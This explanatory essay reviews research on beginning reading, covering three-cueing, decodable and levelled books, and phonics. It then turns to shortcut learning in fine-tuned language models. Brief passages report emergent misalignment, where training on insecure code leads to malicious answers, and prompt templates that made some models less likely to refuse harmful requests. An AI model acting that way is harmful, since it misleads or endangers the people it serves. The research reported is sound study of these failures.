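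He also thinks that early success keeps children interested, whereas embarrassment can make them give up. Sounding out is hard work for beginners, who already know a lot of spoken language and will naturally use it. Schwartz counts early decodable books among "texts that don't make sense". A teacher with 43 years' experience in New Zealand commented on Shanahan's article that her pupils read with better phrasing in levelled books than in decodable ones, which often contained contrived sentences and words the children never used. But these pupils had begun with phonics and decodable books, so her experience supports adding natural language once children can decode a little. It gives weaker support for starting with predictable books.

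Supporters of whole language, the movement that grew out of Goodman's theory, also recommended reading predictable books repeatedly to build fluency. In *Fluency from the First*, Hiebert and Fisher (2014) consider the evidence for this limited. They suggest that many beginners may be repeating the words from memory of their sound, in which case reading a book aloud smoothly is little evidence of how well they can read.

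The bicycle comparison is also awkward, because training wheels let a child practise nearly everything except balance. The print conventions that Schwartz lists are worth learning, but a child can learn them without being able to read a new word. He expects children to start relying on letters because they also write and study words separately, which eventually makes using the letters the easiest method. That is plausible, since writing and word study, like the plain pages in the dog example, have no picture to supply the answer. But then much of the learning about letters comes from those activities, and a child who does little of them could depend on pictures for a long time.

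Goldberg, the Oakland teacher whose pupils had memorised their books, believes this happened in her classroom. She taught some first-graders with three-cueing and others with phonics, and told Hanford it was very hard to stop the three-cueing group from guessing words from pictures. When she and a colleague asked children what made them good readers, a girl from the phonics group said she looked at the words and sounded them out. A girl from the three-cueing group said, "I look at the pictures and I read it." One teacher's recollections can't establish how common this is, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

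Many children receive both kinds of book. According to Five from Five, a survey in Western Australia found that more than half of teachers gave beginners both decodable and predictable texts, although almost all of them reported teaching systematic phonics. Five from Five expects this to confuse children, who practise sounding out in one book and guessing in the next. Juel and Roper/Schneider, quoted on the forum of IFERI, a reading-instruction foundation, suggested that the words in early books may influence how children identify words more than the teaching method does. If so, phonics lessons may not make up for books in which phonics is no use.

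### Why critics want children to use the letters

In 1975 the psychologist Keith Stanovich and a fellow graduate student tested Goodman's idea. They expected skilled readers to rely more on context than poor readers did, but found that poor readers relied on it more. Hanford reports that many later experiments have confirmed this result. Even skilled readers can correctly predict only a fraction of the words in a text, so guessing is unreliable for everyone.

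Studies of eye movements show the same pattern. Shanahan cites research in which good readers looked at all the letters. In another experiment, presented to the Society for the Scientific Study of Reading, three groups of college students read sentences silently. The most proficient group initially spent about as long on unpredictable words as on predictable ones, while predictability strongly affected the weakest group. This is why critics call guessing the habit of weak readers, and why some American states have banned teaching three-cueing.

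These results are strong evidence against Goodman's description of skilled reading, but they don't rebut Schwartz, who already accepts them. An argument about beginners has to explain what a child loses by naming a word from its picture. Share offered an explanation in 1995 with the *self-teaching hypothesis*, which holds that readers learn an unfamiliar word's spelling by decoding it.

Suppose a girl who knows the spoken word "sand" meets it in print for the first time. She sounds out the four letters and recognises the word, so she can connect its exact spelling with its sound and meaning. After a few encounters like this, she will recognise "sand" at once. She learns each word separately, so she may already know "the" by sight while still sounding out "sand". A boy who says "sand" because he can see a beach in the picture gives the same answer, but he hasn't had to work through the spelling.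 If Share is right, he has missed some of the practice that would have made the word familiar, and he may be no better prepared when it appears without a picture.

Context still matters in this account because English spelling is often ambiguous. A child might read "bread" to rhyme with "bead", notice that "a slice of breed" makes no sense, and try another vowel sound. This child started with the letters, unlike the children in the lesson about the fox and the bear. Shanahan regards checking that a word makes sense in context as an essential second step in decoding, and supports teaching it.

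### Pictures beside words

If children rely partly on pictures to identify words, they should do better while the pictures are there and worse when they are gone. The psychologist S. Jay Samuels tested this in 1967 with young children learning to read four words. Some saw only the printed word, while others saw it with a simple or a more complex picture. During practice, the children with pictures gave more correct answers. When Samuels tested everyone without pictures, the children who had practised with the word alone did best.

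The material that produced the higher training score produced less learning, as measured by a test of the target skill. Samuels attributed this to the picture drawing attention away from the word. Cue competition would reduce learning even in children who attended to both.

Samuels also ran a classroom experiment with first-graders. Poorer readers learned more words without a picture, but for better readers the difference was too small to be reliable. Neither experiment shows that illustrations harm children over a year of schooling, because the children learned a handful of words in a short time. Recognising those words later also does not show that they could sound out new ones. Pictures may help children follow a story, which a test of single words does not measure.

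### Reading the same book ten times

Francine Johnston's 2000 study came closer to ordinary classroom practice. Johnston measured how many unfamiliar words first-graders learned by rereading predictable texts. Hiebert reports that after at least ten readings, most children had learned only a limited number of these words, and those who began with low reading levels had learned about 4% to 5%, or roughly one word in 20.

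The low figure is good evidence that a child can become very familiar with a predictable book and still be unable to read most of its new words. It is weaker evidence about the cause. Hiebert and Fisher attribute the result to memory for the sound of the text, but children with low reading levels might also have learned few words from ten readings of another kind of book. The figure also measures only knowledge of words that were in the books. A child could learn very few of them as wholes while picking up some letter-sound knowledge, or learn many of them and still be unable to decode a new one. Over a year, children could also learn the same words from lessons and other books.

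### Two invented languages

Naming the animal in a picture differs from reading its name, because a printed word has parts that recur in other words. Someone who knows the sound of each letter can read a word that nobody has taught her, but she can't work out the name of a new object from the names of other objects. Quinn, Taylor and Davis (2017), in *Learning and retrieving holistic and componential visual-verbal associations*, taught adults to read artificial words and to name artificial objects over two days, and found that learning by parts distinguished reading from naming.

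In *Comparing and Validating Methods of Reading Instruction Using Behavioural and Neural Findings* (2017), Taylor, Davis and Rastle studied what happens when lessons emphasise these parts. They taught 24 English-speaking adults two small languages, each with 24 invented words such as "buv" and "sig". Every word had a familiar meaning, such as an animal or a tool, and its own spelling in an unfamiliar alphabet with one symbol for each sound. The participants first learned the spoken words and their meanings, then practised reading for about an hour and a half a day over eight days.

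For one language, the participants did three times as much practice connecting print with sound, by reading aloud, spelling and matching rhymes. For the other, they did three times as much practice connecting print with meaning, by translating written words into English, finding the written words for pictures, and sorting words into categories. Taylor and colleagues varied which words and alphabet went with each kind of training, so that an easier alphabet could not explain the results.

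Throughout training, the participants read aloud more accurately and quickly in the language with more sound practice. For most of that time, they gave meanings as accurately in that language as in the other, though more slowly, even though they had practised meanings only a third as often in it. When Taylor and colleagues compared the first eight times that participants gave the meanings in each language, accuracy was higher in the sound-focused language. Participants had done much more additional practice in that language by the eighth attempt, but this alone doesn't explain the benefit, because extra meaning practice brought no similar advantage in reading aloud.

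By the end, the participants could read aloud and translate more than 90% of the trained words in both languages. Where their results still differed, they did better on the task they had practised most. They read about 80% of new words correctly in both languages, and sound-focused training made them faster but not reliably more accurate. Brain scans suggested that reading aloud took more effort after meaning-focused training, but showed no difference when participants gave the meanings.

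The similar scores on new words are not surprising, because participants practised sounds every day even when learning the meaning-focused language. Each alphabet had 12 consonants and four vowels, which could spell 576 consonant-vowel-consonant words, and the participants had practised 24 of these. They could not have read the untrained words by remembering whole words. The experiment therefore compares more sound practice with less, and does not measure what happens to a learner who gets none.

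Taylor and colleagues conclude that schools should adopt phonics and reject approaches that teach several cues. Their results support giving priority to letter-sound relationships, but the experiment did not test three-cueing as teachers use it. Participants in the meaning-focused lessons still had to look at the print, because no sentence frame or picture gave away the written word. If children in a classroom can get by without looking at the print, their decoding could suffer more than the experiment suggests.

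The participants were also adults who already knew that letters stand for sounds, which a five-year-old may still have to discover. They trained for about 12 hours on perfectly regular alphabets, with few enough words to memorise them all. A child in her first year of school meets far more words, many of them irregular, and has months in which an early advantage could grow or disappear. Only comparisons of children over those months can show which happens.

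## Which books lead to better reading?

Arguments about beginners' books often combine the claim that children benefit from systematic phonics, in which lessons teach letter-sound relationships in a planned order, with the claim that they learn more from decodable books than from other books. The first claim has much better support.

Loewus (2026) reports in *The Cost of Over-Teaching Phonics* that five decades of research have shown that beginners benefit from systematic phonics, and none of the researchers she interviewed questioned the need to teach letter-sound relationships explicitly. The National Reading Panel, which reviewed the research for the US Congress, recommended systematic phonics in 2000. But it found too little evidence to reach a conclusion about decodable text, according to *The influence of decodability in early reading text on reading achievement* (Cheatham and Allor,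 2012). Trials of phonics seldom show whether decodable text helps, because many programmes combine the lessons with decodable books. For example, the US government's What Works Clearinghouse (2010) reviewed a randomised trial of phonics tutoring with 46 first-graders and found a significant benefit for their knowledge of letters and sounds. The children also read decodable books, so the trial can't show how much the books contributed. Shanahan points out that phonics programmes without decodable books seem to do well too.

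### Trials that changed the books

A fair test of the second claim would give every child the same lessons and change only the books. Juel and Roper/Schneider came close to this in a 1985 study, which led them to suggest that early books influence how children identify words. They followed 93 first-graders of average ability for a year. One group read a series with many decodable words, and the other read a series built around common words. The decodable group was better at reading invented words in late autumn and in February. By the end of the year this advantage had gone, and the groups did not differ on standardised tests of decoding, vocabulary and comprehension.

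Although their overall scores were the same, the two groups seemed to use different cues to read words. In the decodable group, how decodable a word was best predicted whether children could read it. In the other group, a word's length and how often it had appeared also mattered, which suggests that these children relied more on what words looked like. At the end of the year, the decodable group was also better at reading words that had appeared only in the other group's books.

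The two series in this study became almost indistinguishable after the earliest books, so it mainly tests the effect of a difference in the first months. Reviewers also disagree about the lessons. Cheatham and Allor describe identical scripted phonics for everyone, while Shanahan says the decodable group received more explicit phonics. If he is right, the lessons might explain the early advantage.

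Boylin's 1998 study compared decodable books with predictable ones, which is closer to the dispute in schools. According to Hiebert's *Considering Decodable Texts* (2024), one group of first-graders read predictable books, a second read decodable books, and a third read decodable books and was explicitly taught to decode. At the end of the year, the first two groups did not differ on any literacy measure. The explicit teaching improved word recognition by the second round of tests, but that advantage had disappeared by the third. Hiebert gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how large a difference Boylin could have missed.

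*Effects of reading decodable texts in supplemental first-grade tutoring* (Jenkins, Peyton and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial that *Decodable Texts*, an online review for teachers, describes as arguably the best research on the question. The trial randomly assigned 79 struggling first-graders to tutoring with more decodable or less decodable storybooks. Tutors taught both groups the same phonics programme for half an hour a day, four days a week, for 25 weeks. Another 20 children received no tutoring. Both tutored groups did better than the untutored children in decoding, word reading, passage reading and comprehension, but they did not differ significantly from each other on any final test.

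In *A systematic literature review of decodable and levelled reading books*, Birch, Sharp and colleagues (2022) converted these results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average gains divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect of 0.2 would move a typical child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Compared with no tutoring, tutoring had a very large effect, and the choice of books made at most a small difference to it. The effect on decoding was 1.47 with the more decodable books and 1.25 with the less decodable ones. For word recognition the effects were 1.06 and 0.96, and for spelling 0.72 and 0.64.

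The difference between the two sets of books also shrank as the lessons went on. In the first third of the lessons, children could use what they had been taught to decode 85% of the words in the more decodable books and 11% in the less decodable ones. By the last third, these figures were 80% and 69%. More than half of the children in both groups also read decodable books in their regular classes. The tutors encouraged everyone to sound words out, which may have kept children with the less decodable books from forming a habit of guessing.

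Price-Mohr and Price (2020) taught two groups of 18 British children aged four and five from parallel sets of 12 books, one about 88% decodable and the other about 36%. After 45 hours of teaching over 30 weeks, the children with the less decodable books had better comprehension. According to *Decodable Texts*, this was the only significant difference, and the children had been too young to take the comprehension test at the start. With such small groups, a pre-existing difference could account for much of the result. In an earlier trial of only 12 children by the same researchers, those with less decodable books made more progress in word reading.

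### Easier to read, or better to learn from?

Only three of the seven studies that Cheatham and Allor reviewed compared children after practising with different books. The other four measured how well children read various books at a single point in time. In one of these four, 248 second-graders read 15 passages, and the proportion of decodable words accounted for 23% of the variation in fluency. For the weaker readers, decodability was unrelated to fluency or accuracy, possibly because they had not yet learned the patterns that made the words decodable.

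Results like these show which books are easier to read, but an easier book doesn't necessarily teach more. In Samuels's experiment with pictures beside words, the children who did best during practice had learned the least. Mesmer may have found something similar when 74 first-graders read the same books in October, January and May. They read the levelled books more fluently than the decodable ones each time, and the gap grew with practice. Cheatham and Allor suspect that repeated sentences let children memorise the levelled books by ear.

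A smaller experiment by Mesmer (2005) provides better evidence about what children were doing as they read. Its 23 first-graders had the same 20-minute phonics lessons for 14 days. One group read decodable books, in which about 40% of the words matched the lessons, and the other read books in which about 8% did. Both groups substituted wrong words about equally often, but when children with decodable books made errors, the words they said more often shared at least two sounds with the printed word. They also needed to be told fewer words. A child who reads "sad" for "sand" has used some of the letters, whereas one who reads "beach" probably has not. So the decodable books seem to have encouraged children to apply their phonics, although two weeks is too short to show a lasting gain in skill.

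### What the research reviews found

Birch and colleagues found only 11 studies with a comparison group, and judged seven to be at high risk of bias. For struggling readers, they calculated an average effect of 0.41 for levelled books and 0.44 for decodable ones, a difference they called trivial. They still concluded that approaches using levelled books often did better than those with an overt focus on phonics and decodable books.

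Buckingham (2022), in *A defence of decodable books*, objects that this conclusion contradicts Birch and colleagues' own averages. She also criticises the averages themselves, because they give a study of 30 children the same weight as a study of 1,000 and combine trials with very different comparison groups. More specifically, she objects that the levelled average leaves out a trial with older children. Both groups in that trial read levelled books, which would be a reason to exclude it, but the average includes another study in which both groups did. Including the missing trial for every outcome it measured lowers the levelled average from 0.41 to about 0.35 and widens the gap with decodable books from 0.03 to 0.09, which is still small.

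Both sides have commercial connections. Cengage, which Buckingham describes as a publisher of levelled books, funded the review. Buckingham works for MultiLit, a company that sells reading programmes, and accepts that people could make an equivalent charge against advocates of decodable books. She says she held her view before joining the company.

In a much larger analysis, *Text Types and Their Relation to Efficacy in Beginning Reading Interventions* (2023), Pugh, Kearns and Hiebert collected results from 119 interventions for children with reading difficulties, from kindergarten to third grade. They classified each intervention by the books the children read, except for 23 whose published descriptions were too vague. The table gives the average effect of each type of intervention and its difference from interventions without books, as estimated by a statistical model that allows for studies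 with several outcomes. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each difference, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Books in the intervention | Number | Average effect | Difference from no books | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable only | 34 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.34 to 0.10 |
| Other books only | 40 | 0.39 | −0.10 | −0.33 to 0.14 |
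| Both | 8 | 0.65 | 0.28 | −0.09 to 0.65 |
| None | 14 | 0.54 | | |

(The preprint prints the second difference as 0.10, but the interval shows that it should be negative.)

Neither type of book alone did better than no books, and the advantage of using both could be due to chance. When Pugh and colleagues looked only at word-level skills, that advantage was statistically significant, at 0.40 with an interval of 0.02 to 0.78. Even for these skills, the interval for the mixture's advantage over decodable books alone included zero, running from −0.03 to 1.02. Shanahan nevertheless takes the word-level result as evidence that a mixture works significantly better for decoding than the alternatives.

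The case for mixing books also relies on a small number of children. The eight interventions that used both types included only 402 pupils. Without the most successful one, the average effect is 0.52, slightly below the average for interventions with no books. Mixing may still be a good idea. Pugh and colleagues suggest that decodable books give practice with letter-sound patterns, while levelled books give practice with very common words, many of which have irregular spellings. The 100 most common words make up about half of all text.

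In a simulation relevant to this suggestion, Hiebert and her colleagues trained a computer model on words from two decodable series and one non-decodable series. The model did better on the words from the non-decodable books, which included more common words. Among words that appeared in only one type of book, it did better on those from the decodable books. A simulation of single words leaves out pictures and sentence frames, so it can't show whether a child would rely on them.

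The most favourable recent result for decodable books comes from Dennis Murphy Odo's meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of children without reading disabilities. *Study provides insights into the use of decodable texts* (2024), a press release from his university, reports average effects of 0.20 for reading words and 0.30 for reading invented words. An effect of 0.30 would move a typical child to about the 62nd percentile. Odo concluded that schools should use decodable books alongside other materials.

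### Why the results disagree

Odo's higher figure is for invented words, which probably matters because a child can't recognise a word such as "buv" by sight or guess it from context, so reading it is a fairly direct test of decoding. Comprehension tests also depend on vocabulary and general knowledge, which decodable books are not designed to teach. A review that averages many outcomes can therefore understate an effect on decoding.

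The reviews also make different comparisons. Pugh and colleagues compared each type of book with no books, mostly using different trials for each type. The interventions that used no decodable books often had more intensive teaching. Of these, 63% were one-to-one, compared with 26% of those that used only decodable books. Some of the one-to-one programmes also gave their teachers a year of training. These differences could hide an advantage of decodable books.

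In a trial by Denton and colleagues, struggling first-graders gained more from explicit phonics with decodable books than from guided reading with levelled books. Birch and colleagues put the effects on decoding, compared with ordinary teaching, at 0.39 for the phonics group and 0.16 for the guided reading group. According to Hiebert, the two groups did not differ significantly. Even a clear difference would not have shown that the books caused it, because the lessons were different too.

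Loose definitions also make the evidence harder to interpret. Birch and colleagues counted both of Price-Mohr and Price's sets as levelled, including the one that was 88% decodable. Pugh and colleagues counted one intervention as decodable even though it used levelled books, arranged to follow a phonics curriculum. Their category of other books included everything from levelled readers to newspapers, so it does not isolate the predictable books that critics worry about most.

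Decodable books have also changed. Pugh and colleagues compared similar-sized samples from two series. A series from the 1970s, like those Juel and Roper/Schneider studied, had 81 different short-vowel words, each appearing 18 times on average. One from the 2010s had 331, each appearing six times on average. Children meet more patterns in the newer series but get less practice with each word, and a measure of decodability would not show this difference.

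### Does the book matter less than the lesson?

The effect may be weak because good lessons largely make up for the choice of book. The trial by Jenkins and colleagues supports this, since both tutored groups learned far more than the untutored one. The interventions without books also support it, since children in them gained at least as much as children who read one type of book.

The earlier example of pages with and without pictures suggests how this could work. The plain pages eventually taught the letters, however many illustrated pages came between them. Phonics lessons resemble plain pages because children usually have to read the words without a picture. If every group gets these lessons, the choice of book should affect how quickly children learn to rely on letters, and the difference between groups should then shrink. Juel and Roper/Schneider found this pattern with invented words,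 but the evidence is not conclusive because their two series of books also became more alike.

Poor tests are a less convincing explanation. They could have hidden an effect in some of the reviews, but Jenkins and colleagues tested children on invented words and still found no significant difference. Neither did Juel and Roper/Schneider, who used a standardised test of decoding at the end of the year. Anyone who believes decodable books have a large effect would have to argue that even direct tests of decoding missed it.

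Most of the trials were too small to detect a small effect reliably, so they cannot rule one out. With 40 children in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.63. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.30, a trial would need about 175 children in each group, and for 0.20, nearly 400. Only three of the 11 studies in the review by Birch and colleagues had more than 200 participants in total. In the Jenkins trial, the more decodable books had an advantage of 0.22 for decoding, about the size of Odo's averages. The trial is therefore compatible with his result, but also with no effect.

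The evidence suggests that decodable books are unlikely to have a large advantage when children already receive good phonics lessons, though a small advantage in decoding is plausible, especially in the first months. The mechanism predicts that predictable books do the most harm to children who receive little or no phonics, but how much the type of book matters for these children is much less certain, because most of the trials taught phonics to every group.

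### Laws and reading levels

Legislators have gone further than these trials. Loewus reports that nearly all American states have passed laws on the "science of reading", some of which prohibit three-cueing. For a book to count as decodable, California requires at least 75% of its words to be decodable, and Texas requires 80%. Pugh and colleagues found no research that supports either threshold. In Australia, according to Buckingham, the latest national curriculum endorses replacing predictable books with decodable ones in the first years of school.

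A ban on three-cueing and a requirement to use decodable books need separate justifications. The evidence that skilled readers identify words from their letters is a good reason not to teach children to guess from pictures, but it doesn't establish how many of the words in a book should be decodable. A school could stop teaching three-cueing and keep many of its levelled books, particularly the higher-level ones, which have no repeated sentence pattern for children to recite.

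Recent research gives teachers better ways to choose among those books. The *Education Week* reporter Sarah Schwartz (2026) writes in *How Should Teachers Select Books for Young Readers?* that in Bruner's experiment with stories at a single level, using easier or harder words changed first-graders' accuracy by about 7 to 11 percentage points. The children had more trouble with words that contained more sounds, had less predictable spellings or were rare in conversation. In a separate analysis of test results from 650 second-graders, children had difficulty with complicated vowel spellings and with words whose meaning they did not know.

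Both studies concern how hard a passage is to read, and neither compares how much children learn from easier and harder ones. A third study measured the progress of 110 struggling third-graders, who all received some teaching in decoding. One group read texts with limited vocabulary. The other read texts with richer content and had lessons focused on long words that were important to the subject or especially hard to decode. After 60 sessions, the second group read new passages more accurately than the first, and just as fluently. Harder books may therefore be useful once children can decode simple words, provided someone teaches them how to tackle difficult words. Hiebert was an author of all three studies and runs TextProject, a non-profit that produces free reading materials.

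### How much phonics is enough?

Some supporters of phonics now worry that schools are teaching too much of it. The psychologist Mark Seidenberg, who helped persuade the public that reading lessons should be based on scientific evidence, told Loewus that children need only enough phonics to reach "escape velocity", the point at which they can work out further patterns for themselves as they read. He thinks most children should need no explicit phonics after first grade, but many state laws cover lessons up to third grade.

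The argument depends on how many spelling patterns English has. Devin Kearns, who co-wrote the 2023 meta-analysis, and his colleagues catalogued 350 links between sounds and spellings in a database of 13,000 words. They calculated how many words a child could read after learning only some of these links. Teaching about 95 to 110 seemed most worthwhile, because each further pattern applied to few words. For example, a teacher might cover *oa* as in "road" and leave out *oa* as in "broad". Seidenberg considers even 100 patterns far too many. He is working on a programme that would teach 100 carefully chosen words and leave children to infer the rest, but nobody has tested it yet.

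The main drawback of teaching more phonics rules is the time it takes. Children usually read connected text at the end of a phonics lesson, so a long list of rules can leave only a few minutes for it. Seidenberg says real reading is being "squeezed out". Struggling readers may be hurt most by this, since they need more repetition of the most common patterns and can become confused when teachers ask them to recite rules.

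Shanahan has a related concern about giving children only decodable books. Readers gradually learn how often a spelling has each of its sounds. For example, the letter *b* nearly always has its usual sound but is silent in "climb". Books that leave out the exceptions give children a misleading sample. He cites work from 1973 in which adults matched letters with sounds in proportions closer to those in children's primers than to those in English as a whole. This evidence is indirect, and Shanahan notes that levelled books can distort the proportions too.

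Nobody knows how much phonics is enough for a given child, and the amount almost certainly varies. Carol Connor found that first-graders who started with weak skills did best with more explicit teaching. Those who started with strong decoding and vocabulary improved more when they spent more time working independently.

The warning about over-teaching is compatible with the case against guessing from pictures. Seidenberg expects children to learn most patterns from their own reading, and under Share's self-teaching hypothesis they can do this only if they decode unfamiliar words. Books that let a child guess are therefore more harmful if she leaves phonics lessons early.

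## Which regularities in fine-tuning examples do language models exploit?

Reading researchers can seldom change a child's books without also changing the lessons, but language-model researchers can add a single regularity to a training set, fine-tune a model on it, and compare that model with one fine-tuned on similar examples without the regularity. They can also search a released model's training data for the source of an odd behavior.

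The first well-known cases came from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Paid workers wrote many of the second sentences and left cues in them. Contradictions often contained words such as "not", and sentences that followed from the first often repeated its words. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier could do far better than chance when it saw only the second sentence. A year later McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published a conflict test called HANS. It uses pairs such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which share most of their words although the second does not follow from the first. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, did much worse on such pairs than on ordinary test questions because it tended to treat shared words as a sign that the second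 sentence followed. Newer datasets still contain this cue, including *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of inference questions about Southeast Asian cultures. A rule that only measured word overlap scored 57% before the researchers filtered the questions and 40% on the hardest filtered set, while guessing would score about 33%.

### Sentence patterns

Language models can use the grammar of a prompt as a cue, just as they can use its words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) took facts from Wikipedia that link two names, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by subject area, such as countries, film directors or places of birth. They gave each area its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. A fact about a country, for instance, might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They fine-tuned three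 sizes of OLMo-2, an openly published language model, on 21,606 such examples.

To find out what the models had learned, Shaib and colleagues asked for the second name in five kinds of prompt. They illustrate these with a simpler question:

| Prompt | Example | Keeps the grammar? | Keeps the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
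| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

They tested every fact in its own area's pattern (in-domain) and in a different area's pattern (cross-domain), so a fact about a country might appear in the pattern for genres.

A model counts as relying on the link between grammar and subject if it does well on in-domain prompts and its score falls sharply when the same facts appear in another subject's grammatical pattern. A model that has memorised that Paris goes with France meets only the first condition, because changing the pattern doesn't affect its answer. The antonym and disfluent prompts help to distinguish reliance on grammar from reliance on vocabulary. A model that relies on particular words should fail when those words change, whereas one that relies on grammar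 should still answer "France".

The largest model, with 13 billion weights, scored 0.94 on exact in-domain prompts and 0.40 on exact cross-domain ones. It scored 0.93 on both synonym and antonym in-domain prompts, so reversing the sentence's meaning made no difference. But it scored only 0.13 on disfluent prompts, which had the right sequence of parts of speech but used words that made no sense together.

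The fall between areas is hard to interpret because Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, so no sentence states what kind of association it means. A person asked what Paris has "a fundamental association with" could reasonably say France, the Seine or fashion. Only the grammatical pattern showed which kind of answer to give, and the models learned to use it. This shows that a model readily attaches a meaning to grammar, but not that it would follow grammar over a clear statement of the question.

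The tests on released models use more natural prompts. Shaib and colleagues took tasks from FlanV2, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions using fixed templates. In judging the sentiment of tweets, accuracy on synonym prompts fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, and from 1.00 to 0.44 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both conditions. Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these datasets, and Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative.

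These tests also have a selection problem. Only the developers know which templates a commercial model saw with which items, so the researchers counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. A synonym prompt lightly rewords one that the model has already got right or wrong, so any model whose answers vary with the wording would show a gap between in-domain and cross-domain results, whatever the reason. Shaib and colleagues also found that prompts in a pattern borrowed from another kind of task could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

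Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, provide firmer evidence about a released model, Tülu 3, because they traced its habits to particular training examples. Its developer, Ai2, has published all the model's training data. They first searched for prompts that produced inappropriate answers. Then they looked for training answers that resembled the bad answer, and counted which features the prompts for those answers shared.

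Tülu 3 tends to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data include about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that correct the false assumption. The model learned to contradict questions of this form even when the assumption is true. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training new models. The error became rarer when they removed some of the false questions or added true ones with ordinary answers. All these models still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

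Other cues had even less to do with the task. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single set of programming exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions about language with computer code. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. Most answers in that dataset call algebra software that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their content, the model simulated using the software 50% more often, and its accuracy fell. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics did not remove this behavior.

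Murray and colleagues also rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for short answers. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and accuracy dropped by 14%. The results of a comparison model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed, so the layout had not made the questions themselves harder.

### Instructions that never change

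Fine-tuned models can also fail when a part of the prompt that was identical in every training example changes. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each prompt showed a board and listed the possible answers: up, down, left and right. The example answer was the next move in a correct solution. After training on 3,981 such examples, Qwen solved 98% of new puzzles and Llama 92%. When the researchers renamed the moves in the instruction, so that 1 meant up, 2 meant down, and so on, neither model solved any puzzles.

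Both models could follow such instructions at first. Early in training, most of their answers to the altered prompts used the new names. This share soon fell because the instruction was the same in every training example, so the board alone predicted the right answer as well as the board and the instruction together did. A model that always writes "up" has the same error on each of these examples as a model that checks the instruction for the name for "up". Similarly, a child reading the animal book can stop looking at the repeated words "I see a" and make no mistakes until a page begins "I hear a".

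The zero scores alone could mean that the new names had confused the models so much that they no longer knew where to move. Lin and colleagues ruled this out with what they call a fake environment. The prompt again stated that 1 meant up, but the scoring program accepted only the original words, so a model could solve puzzles only by ignoring the instruction. Qwen solved 93% of them and Llama 90%, which showed that they were still choosing good moves but naming them as they had in training.

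Results from a card game were less uniform. The player combines the values of four cards to make 24, and in training the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. When the instruction changed their value to 5 or 7, Llama's success rate fell from 71% to zero. It scored 68% in a fake environment that still counted them as 10, so it had evidently ignored the new rule. Qwen still won about a quarter of the games under the new rules and scored 1% in the fake environment, so its remaining failures need some other explanation.

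To stop the models from ignoring the instruction, Lin and colleagues changed it from one example to the next. For every Sokoban example, they drew four random words and stated in the prompt which word meant which direction. The board still determined the best direction, but the right word now depended on definitions that were different each time. A model that skipped them could only guess. The table gives the share of puzzles solved after each kind of training:

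| Model | Action names in training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Fixed | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Qwen | Random | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama | Fixed | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama | Random | 91% | 89% | 91% | 85% | 0% |

These scores are slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues reported the saved version of each model that did best on average across the tests, but that could not produce differences this large. In the card game, they trained the models on several values for the face cards, always stated in the prompt. Llama then won 64% of games when the face cards counted as 5 and 72% when they counted as 7. Qwen won 71% and 70%, respectively, and also improved from 61% to 78% under the original rule.

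Varying the instruction taught the models to use it instead of a shortcut, but did not make them better at the games. On a larger Sokoban board, Qwen's success rate fell from 64% with fixed names to 53% with random ones. When face cards counted as 12, a value absent from training, neither model won more than 10% of games.

A feature shared by all the example answers can affect a model's behavior far beyond the training task. Fine-tuning a programming model on code with security flaws can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions about ethics or personal problems, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as a kind of shortcut learning, in which the model can fit examples of a narrow task by adopting a broader property they all share. The paper supports this account with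 a training method that blocks new reliance on the shared property. In a model with 32 billion weights, the method removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the improvement on the task. The shared property is a cue only in a loose sense, though, because no feature of the prompt indicates when to give a malicious answer.

### Stray words and preferred answers

A model can use a cue that has no sensible connection to the task. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted one date at a random place in every training text of one class and left the other class unchanged. They fine-tuned models with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which reduces the resources needed for training by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small number of additional ones. The *rank* determines the number of additional weights.

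They then added a date to all 25,000 film reviews in a test set. A model that had learned to associate dates with the first class put 24,686 reviews in that class, and one that had learned to associate them with the second class put 24,488 in the second. A model without this training split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997. The standard version of this test set has 12,500 reviews in each class, so the date was misleading for half of them. The first model could have labelled at most 314 of those correctly, a conflict score of no more than 2.5%.

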